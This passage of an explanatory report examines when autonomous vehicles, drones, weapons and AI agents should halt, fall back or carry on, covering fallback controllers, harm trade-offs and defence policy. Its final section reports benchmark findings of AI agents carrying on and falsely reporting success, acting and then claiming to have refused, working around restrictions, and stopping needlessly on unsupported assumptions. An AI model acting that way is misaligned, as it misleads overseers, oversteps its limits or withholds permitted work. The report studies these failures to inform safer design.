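More than half of the interventions were therefore unnecessary. They would have caused little disruption, because the car could resume its normal path as soon as a check succeeded. The longest would have lasted 1.75 seconds and reduced the car's speed by about 30%. But other drivers never experienced these interventions, so the recordings cannot show how they would have reacted to a car that slowed down for no visible reason.

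*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) builds the same requirement into software that chooses among several driving behaviours. Each behaviour must supply an emergency path as well as a normal one. If the emergency path could lead to a collision under worst-case assumptions, the software rejects the behaviour and tries another. The software also has further layers of fallback.

### When the system can no longer see

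Pek and Althoff's program needs the positions of the other road users. A drone or aircraft that relies on a neural network to interpret its camera images may lose such information altogether. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) presents a controller designed for this case.

Engineers start by looking for a recovery set, a group of states in which the system can stay safe using only its remaining reliable measurements. For example, a drone that has landed in a field no longer needs to detect obstacles in the air, and a taxiing aircraft that has stopped no longer needs to measure its distance from the centre line.

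The controller then uses model predictive control, which plans a few seconds ahead, carries out only the first step, and plans again. At each step it calculates a normal plan that continues the task using the camera and a fallback plan that reaches the recovery set without it. Both plans must begin with the same command, so if a monitor detects at the next step that the camera's estimates have become unreliable, the controller can still follow the rest of the fallback plan.

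In a simulation, a drone had to cross a road where it was not allowed to land. It slowed down on the near side, where it could still land safely, and crossed only after finding a path it could follow to the far side without its camera. A drone whose controller looked for a fallback only after the camera failed came down on the road. The monitor in these simulations made no errors.

A harder test used a simulated aircraft whose neural network had learned from 40,000 images of a runway on clear mornings. When heavy rain began, its position estimates became so poor that the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 trial runs. Sinha and colleagues then recorded 100 runs in varied weather to set their monitor's threshold, and made braking to a stop the aircraft's fallback. In the runs they tested with a 10% limit on the risk of failure, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the runs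 in which it stopped would otherwise have ended in failure.

Their guarantee is a probability. Over one run, the chance of staying within all the safety limits is at least

1 − *δ* − 1/(*n* + 1) − *D*

where *δ* is the miss rate the designers accept, *n* is the number of recorded runs in which perception failed, and *D*, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much failures in service differ from the recorded ones. With *δ* at 5%, 39 recorded failures and no difference, the guarantee is 92.5%. If *D* is 0.3, it falls to 62.5%. The designers can choose *δ* and increase *n*, but they cannot measure *D* for a kind of failure that nobody has recorded.

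### Keeping options open during a slow decision

Sometimes a system detects something strange and needs a few seconds to work out whether it matters. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a delivery drone that consults a large language model when this happens.

A small, fast model on the drone compares a description of each scene with descriptions from earlier, ordinary flights. If it finds no close match, the drone sends the scene to a larger model, which decides whether the drone should continue or use a fallback, such as landing in a field or a car park. The larger model may recognise, for example, that a rooftop landing pad is unsafe because the building is on fire, even though the drone could physically land there.

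While the drone waits for an answer, it must not fly past the last point from which it could still reach the field. The controller therefore plans a path to each fallback and requires all the paths to be identical until the latest time the answer could arrive. The drone slows down and descends so that it can still take any of the paths when the answer arrives.

In 500 simulated scenarios, the new controller reached the fallback chosen by the language model every time. The 2023 controller, which doesn't account for the model's delay, did so in 23% of them, and a controller that planned a fallback only after detecting danger did so in 15%. A real drone using the new procedure landed as planned after the model classified an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground as harmless, and diverted when another drone was occupying its landing site.

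The 100% result means that the drone could reach the place the model chose, but the model may still have chosen badly. In a separate test on written descriptions of unusual flight scenes, GPT-4 judged correctly in 90% of cases whether a fallback was needed, and it missed 11% of the dangerous scenes. Newer models may well do better, but the controller's proof does not cover their judgement.

The proof also requires a limit on how long the model takes to answer. The simulation assumed at most 1.5 seconds, but when the researchers queried models from the drone's computer, GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9. Even with a faster model, designers have to choose a limit and decide what happens if the answer is late. Sinha and colleagues leave the automatic choice of a fallback after a timeout to future work.

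A human operator could take the language model's place. The vehicle would keep several manoeuvres available until the operator chose one, up to the longest response time the system allows for. This could work well when answers arrive within seconds. During the San Francisco blackout, when cars waited much longer, they could have kept every option open only by stopping, and they would have needed a good place to stop.

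### What the proofs assume

All these guarantees depend on the world behaving as the model describes, and in an unforeseen situation it may not. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) lists the conditions for a planned path to be safe, including that the vehicle perceives every object properly, knows its true position, and stays within the limits of its tyres' grip. If the vehicle does not detect ice covering the road, every stopping distance it calculates is wrong, and so is every proof that uses one.

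Pek and Althoff's method assumes that the car detects obstacles as soon as they come into view and that other road users obey traffic law. Their experiments capped the predicted speed of pedestrians at 2 metres a second, so the model would not have covered a child running across the road. The calculation can adjust when a particular road user breaks the rules, but only after the car detects the violation.

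The method also leaves out vehicles following in the same lane, because the law requires them to keep a safe distance. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* calls the resulting guarantee "legal safety", meaning that the vehicle never causes an accident as long as others follow the rules. This guarantee is useful for deciding who is liable, but it offers much less to a passenger whose car stops suddenly in front of a tailgating lorry, which could still hit the car.

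A model can also be wrong about how long a vehicle stays safe after the manoeuvre ends. For example, a model that includes a drone's position and speed but not its remaining battery charge may classify hovering as safe indefinitely. A complete guarantee would have to include how long the vehicle can safely stay where it stopped, which is hard to calculate for a city street.

### Why a simple fallback can still help

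The best reply to these objections is that the trusted part of a system can depend on far fewer assumptions than the part it protects. Software has to interpret cones, signs and a worker's gestures to drive through a construction site, but to stop before hitting something, it only has to detect a solid object ahead, measure the distance to it and account for how well the brakes work. Engineers can test those few requirements thoroughly. Pek and Althoff generate their emergency paths without machine learning so that this part of the software is easy to audit and certain to finish its calculation in time.

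A stored emergency path can remain usable after some of the sensors used to plan it fail. If a collision with a deer destroys a car's forward sensors, the car already has a path that allowed for every legal movement of the vehicles it saw a moment earlier. It can follow that path without seeing the road again, provided its steering and brakes work and it can still track its own position.

How much a fallback reduces the risk depends on whether it fails for the same reasons as the main system. Suppose, with invented figures, that the main software makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the fallback fails to correct one error in 1,000. If the failures are unrelated, an accident happens about once in a million hours. But if one error in ten has a cause that also disables the fallback, such as undetected ice, an accident happens about once in 10,000 hours. Improving the fallback in other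 respects would hardly change that rate, so designers should look for shared causes first.

A simple fallback could work for the hanging cable, because a rule that brakes for any solid object in the shuttle's path does not have to recognise a cable. At 20 km/h, with a delay of half a second and braking at 4 metres per second squared, the shuttle can stop within 7 metres. The rule still depends on a sensor that covers the vehicle's full height, because the beam of a laser scanner that scans only at bumper height would pass under the cable.

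## When should a system carry on instead of halting?

Braking for a hanging cable is an easy decision because hitting it is almost certainly worse than stopping. The decision is harder when stopping is dangerous or help may take hours. The system, or the engineers who write its rules, must then compare the expected harm of halting with that of carrying on.

### Comparing the expected harms

Let *S* be the harm a halt causes at once, such as the risk that a following car hits the vehicle. Let *h* be the harm added by each minute of waiting, and *T* the response time in minutes. Carrying on leads to a loss *L* with probability *p*. If the human's answer removes the danger, halting is better when

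*S* + *hT* < *pL*

Suppose the shuttle is approaching the cones and could either stop or follow them into the oncoming lane. In invented units of harm, a head-on collision counts as 100 and has a probability of 0.2, so the expected harm of carrying on is 20. Stopping costs 2 units at once and 0.5 for each minute the shuttle blocks the street. The two options are equally harmful at a wait of

(20 − 2) / 0.5 = 36 minutes

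so the shuttle should halt if it can expect an answer sooner than that.

The table keeps the expected harm of carrying on at 20 and changes only the costs of halting.

| Situation | *S* | *h* per minute | Halting is better for waits up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle in a traffic lane | 2 | 0.5 | 36 minutes |
| Shuttle at a quiet kerb | 2 | 0.01 | 30 hours |
| Rover parked on firm ground | 2 | 0.001 | 12.5 days |
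| Lander during its descent | 100 | Any | No wait at all |

A long delay therefore does not justify carrying on by itself. The rover can wait overnight for a new plan because it loses almost nothing by standing still. The lander should carry on even if its operators could answer within a second, for the same reason that a spacecraft finishes a critical event before it enters safe mode.

Waiting times also vary. Suppose nine requests in ten get an answer after two minutes and the tenth takes six hours. The average wait is 37.8 minutes, so a shuttle that always waits for the answer has an expected harm of 20.9, slightly worse than driving on at once. But it could stop, wait two minutes, and drive on only if no answer has come. The expected harm is then

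2 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 5

because the shuttle avoids the six-hour wait entirely and takes the dangerous route only one time in ten.

### What the comparison leaves out

The probability *p* is hardest to estimate for situations nobody foresaw, because there are no test results for them. Test drives can narrow the range of plausible values for rain or ice. In the shuttle's case, the break-even wait would fall to 6 minutes if *p* were 0.05 and rise to 96 minutes if it were 0.5.

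False alarms reduce *p* further. If only one alarm in 380 is real, as in the earlier monitor example, ignoring an alarm has an expected harm of at most about 0.26, so by this comparison it is better to drive on through every alarm.

A human's answer may also be wrong. If the operator's path around the cones still carries a 10% risk of collision, waiting only halves the risk, and the break-even wait falls from 36 minutes to 16.

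The formula adds up harms that fall on different people. A patient in an ambulance may suffer from the wait, while a road worker would suffer from the collision. The company that runs the shuttle may bear little of either harm, but it loses money on delayed rides. If the company also chooses the numbers used in the formula, it can make its preferred option look safer without making it any safer.

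The formula treats a 20% chance of losing 100 as equal to a certain loss of 20, even if the larger loss is a worker's death, which is irreversible, and the smaller is a passenger's delay. A regulator could therefore set a maximum risk of death that a system may not exceed to save time. Concern about irreversible losses does not always favour halting, since a vehicle that stops under an ice shelf may never be recovered, and a patient in a blocked ambulance may die.

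### Fixed rules or onboard judgement?

Brettin and colleagues come close to defending a rule that a remotely driven vehicle must always come to an adequate stop when it loses its link. German law also requires an autonomous vehicle to stop when its link fails, regardless of the benefits of finishing the trip.

A fixed rule is predictable, so police officers and other drivers can learn what a vehicle will do. Testers can trigger the rule and check the response. After a crash, investigators can find out who approved the rule and whether the vehicle followed it. If the software instead acted on its own estimates of harm, investigators would also have to decide whether those estimates were reasonable at the time.

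One reason to give a system more judgement on board is that stopping in the wrong place can be dangerous. Mut and colleagues would therefore have a vehicle with weakened brakes adjust its limits before stopping, and Rødseth and colleagues doubt that a ship always has a fully safe fallback. Help may never reach a vehicle under ice or a spacecraft with a dead receiver, and if it doesn't, a rule that only allows waiting guarantees that the craft is lost.

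Supporters of fixed rules can reply that these dangers call for better rules, such as a different fallback for each part of a route. A system's estimate of its own risk is also least reliable in new situations, when the system would need it most.

Supporters of onboard judgement can answer that whoever writes a fixed rule is also making a judgement, but without seeing the situation. ispace's lander rejected a correct altitude reading because a rule written before launch classed it as a fault. Both sides can cite the Cruise crash, since either a stricter rule or better judgement would have kept the taxi still.

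Nobody here proposes unlimited judgement, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. For example, the delivery drone that consulted a language model could choose only among landing sites its controller could already reach. A fixed rule works best where stopping does little harm and the trigger is easy to measure. Judgement is more useful where every option is dangerous and the details of the scene determine which is worst.

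### Between halting and carrying on

Even after the shuttle has waited 36 minutes, a one-in-five chance of a head-on collision is a terrible option. Designers can often give the system a better choice than continuing to wait or taking that risk.

A system can continue at reduced capability, for example by restricting its operational domain when a sensor fails. Suppose a shuttle with a damaged sensor has a 20% chance of a loss of 100 at normal speed, but only a 5% chance of a loss of 20 at walking pace. Slowing down reduces the expected loss from 20 to 1, which is less than the expected loss from stopping. On a freeway, slowing to walking pace could increase the danger.

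A vehicle can also drive just far enough to reach a better stopping place. Suppose an answer will take an hour. Waiting in the traffic lane would bring a loss of 2 + 0.5 × 60, or 32 units. If driving to a quiet kerb carries a 2% chance of a loss of 100, the drive adds an expected loss of 2 units, and waiting at the kerb adds 0.6. With the initial 2 units for stopping, the total is 4.6. The benefit depends on the vehicle knowing whether the short drive is safe, and the Cruise taxi did not know.

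Designers can combine these options with a time limit, after which the rule changes, as with Cassini's command-loss timer. A road vehicle might wait two minutes in its lane and then move to the kerb if it had a verified path there. The designers set the limit and the next action in advance, so testers can check both, and the vehicle keeps much of the predictability of a fixed rule.

The change of rule can surprise people. An officer may have walked in front of the shuttle during the two minutes, or an operator may be about to send an answer. The vehicle therefore has to check its surroundings again and give a clear warning before it moves. If it cannot do both, it should stay where it is, even after the time limit.

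### Weapons that lose contact

A system can also stop making one kind of decision and carry on with the rest. An armed drone that loses its link still has to fly somewhere, but its designers can prevent it from choosing new targets.

The U.S. Department of Defense included such a rule in the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The rule applied to semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, on uncrewed vehicles. If communications were degraded or lost, the weapon was not to "autonomously select and engage" targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. It could still attack a target the operator had selected before the link failed.

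The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced that version. It still appears to be current policy, since Tan, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), was still calling for an update to the Pentagon's definitions.

The corresponding paragraph of the 2023 directive leaves out the sentence on lost communications. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons from a special senior review only if they have no mode in which they are intended to work as autonomous weapons. A drone designed to start selecting its own targets when its link fails seems to have such a mode. If so, its developers would normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

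The 2023 directive also has a more general halt rule. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits that its commanders intend. If it cannot, it must end the attack or obtain further input from an operator, and without a link it can only end the attack. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the earlier version limited only the time. Scharre concludes that the department cannot field an autonomous weapon without limits on time and place. These limits resemble an operational design domain. Losing the link does not by itself put a weapon outside them, so an approved autonomous weapon may be able to continue without contact.

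The military objection to a stricter rule is that an enemy could disable the weapon by jamming its radio. The directive lists jamming among the causes of failure and states that minimising failures does not mean avoiding all risk "by never engaging targets". Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, also rejects the common belief that US policy requires a human in the loop. Waiting can be extremely dangerous for a ship under missile attack, so the directive exempts some supervised defensive weapons from the senior review, provided that they target equipment and not people.

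Human Rights Watch (2023) and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic reply that the directive could make autonomous weapons easier to develop instead of adequately controlling them. They ask for transparent reviews, limited use of waivers, and a treaty that prohibits and regulates such weapons.

Their demand for transparency is especially relevant to lost links. If officials can approve exceptions in private, outsiders cannot tell which weapons may keep choosing targets without contact. Militaries want such weapons because links can be jammed, but jamming doesn't make the weapons better at telling a soldier from a civilian. A drone that holds its fire can usually still fly home, so this halt is less dangerous to bystanders than a car stopping on a freeway. It may still endanger the troops the drone was protecting, which is why the two sides weigh the same halt differently.

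### Do AI models stop or ask when they should?

Engineers increasingly use general-purpose AI models to plan what robots do or to carry out long tasks unattended. They can trust such a model with onboard judgement only if it can recognise danger, stop when it should, and carry on when stopping is unnecessary.

Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, tested whether models recognise danger. In one task, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Leaving the knife on the table achieves the goal but is dangerous, while putting it in a closed drawer is safe. The researchers wrote the dangers into each task as logical conditions hidden from the model, so a program could check every plan without using another AI model to judge it.

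Of 23 models, the best planner failed to produce a workable plan in only 0.4% of tasks, but more than 28% of its plans were dangerous. Among 18 open-source models, the share of workable plans rose steeply with model size, ranging from 0.4% to 99.3%. The share of plans that avoided danger, whether or not they worked, ranged only from 38% to 57%. A larger model can therefore complete more tasks safely just because more of its plans work. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting was the safest model, but nearly one in five of its workable plans were dangerous.

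Those tasks always had a safe solution. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested models on instructions that a robot should not carry out without further information, or at all. They generated 6,069 instructions from 1,250 photographs. Examples include putting a keyboard inside a cup and moving "the wooden block" when several were on the table. The best model held back on 39.0% of the instructions, and a model built specifically for robots held back on 16.5%. When an instruction could refer to several objects, the six models usually picked one and proceeded. They asked or declined only 2.6% of the time on average.

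These figures show a strong tendency to guess, but they do not measure how often a robot would cause an accident, because picking the wrong block does little harm. The GPT-5.4 models held back less often at higher reasoning settings. Yeke and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning may have helped the models find workarounds.

An explicit written rule about when to abstain had a much larger effect, raising the robot model's abstention rate from 18.2% to 90.8% on a sample of 1,000 instructions. Adding examples raised it to 93.6%. This only partly supports the case for fixed rules, because every instruction in the test called for restraint, so a robot that refused to do anything would have scored 100%.

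Liu, Zhang and colleagues (*AgentAbstain*, 2026) avoided this problem by testing both errors together. They built 263 pairs of computer tasks, such as managing bookings or files. The two tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should complete one and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right, and one that chooses between the two at random gets at most 25% right. The best of 17 models got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should complete but only 59.1% of those they should not.

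Conflicts in the evidence were the hardest details to notice, such as when a document's label and an official register gave different years. The models got both tasks right in only 28% of these pairs. They also abstained about as often when an action would change something as when they only had to write a report. A system with good judgement would become more cautious as the possible loss grew.

The ways in which the models failed matter for a system working alone. Liu and colleagues classified the runs that should have ended in a refusal or a question:

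| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent held back and explained or asked | 59.9% |
| The agent carried on and reported success | 19.7% |
| The agent held back but did not explain or ask | 17.8% |
| The agent acted and then claimed to have refused | 2.6% |

A system that halts without notifying anyone can be left waiting until somebody happens to check on it. In the last group, the halt came too late. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, an agent cancels a traveller's flight before checking whether another is available. A vehicle could make the same mistake by asking for help only after it has entered the oncoming lane.

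Similar behaviour occurs outside benchmarks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models worked around a restriction, often instead of stopping.

Judging when to ask is a separate skill from refusing. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed three to five essential pieces of information from each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agents could ask a simulated human for the missing information, but they usually discovered what was missing only after starting work. The best model solved about 91% of the database tasks when given all the information, but fewer than 40% when it had to decide what to ask.

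The researchers also penalised unnecessary questions. They measured recall, the share of gaps that an agent asked about, and precision, the share of its questions that were relevant. Their score combines the two:

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so its score is about 15%. A fleet of vehicles that behaved this way would fill the control room's queue with needless requests.

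Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model with rewards based on this score. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and database work. This is the best evidence here that developers can train judgement as well as write rules for it. But the simulated human always answered at once, so the test does not show what an agent would do if nobody replied.

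Agents can also stop too readily. *OptionWorld* (2026), a test of AI models as long-term personal assistants, attributes 18.9% of 1,936 classified failures to agents restricting themselves by waiting or stopping because of an unsupported assumption. In another failed run, an agent tried to ask for clarification on day 10, found its contact unavailable and never tried again, although the deadline was day 22. A time limit that prompted a second attempt might have helped.

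Stronger models released since most of these tests may do better. But Zhang et al. and Liu et al. both found that skill at completing tasks is a poor predictor of restraint, so developers would need to test restraint directly. They would also need to run these tests on actual vehicles, because a photograph or a booking system does not reproduce traffic approaching from behind.

Until then, a cautious design would let an AI model request a halt but not cancel one that a fixed rule requires. The model could then catch some dangers the rule misses, but it would also cause more needless stops. Where halting is itself dangerous, as it is for a drone in flight, the model could choose among fallbacks that simpler software has already checked. If its answer came too late, the system would use a default.
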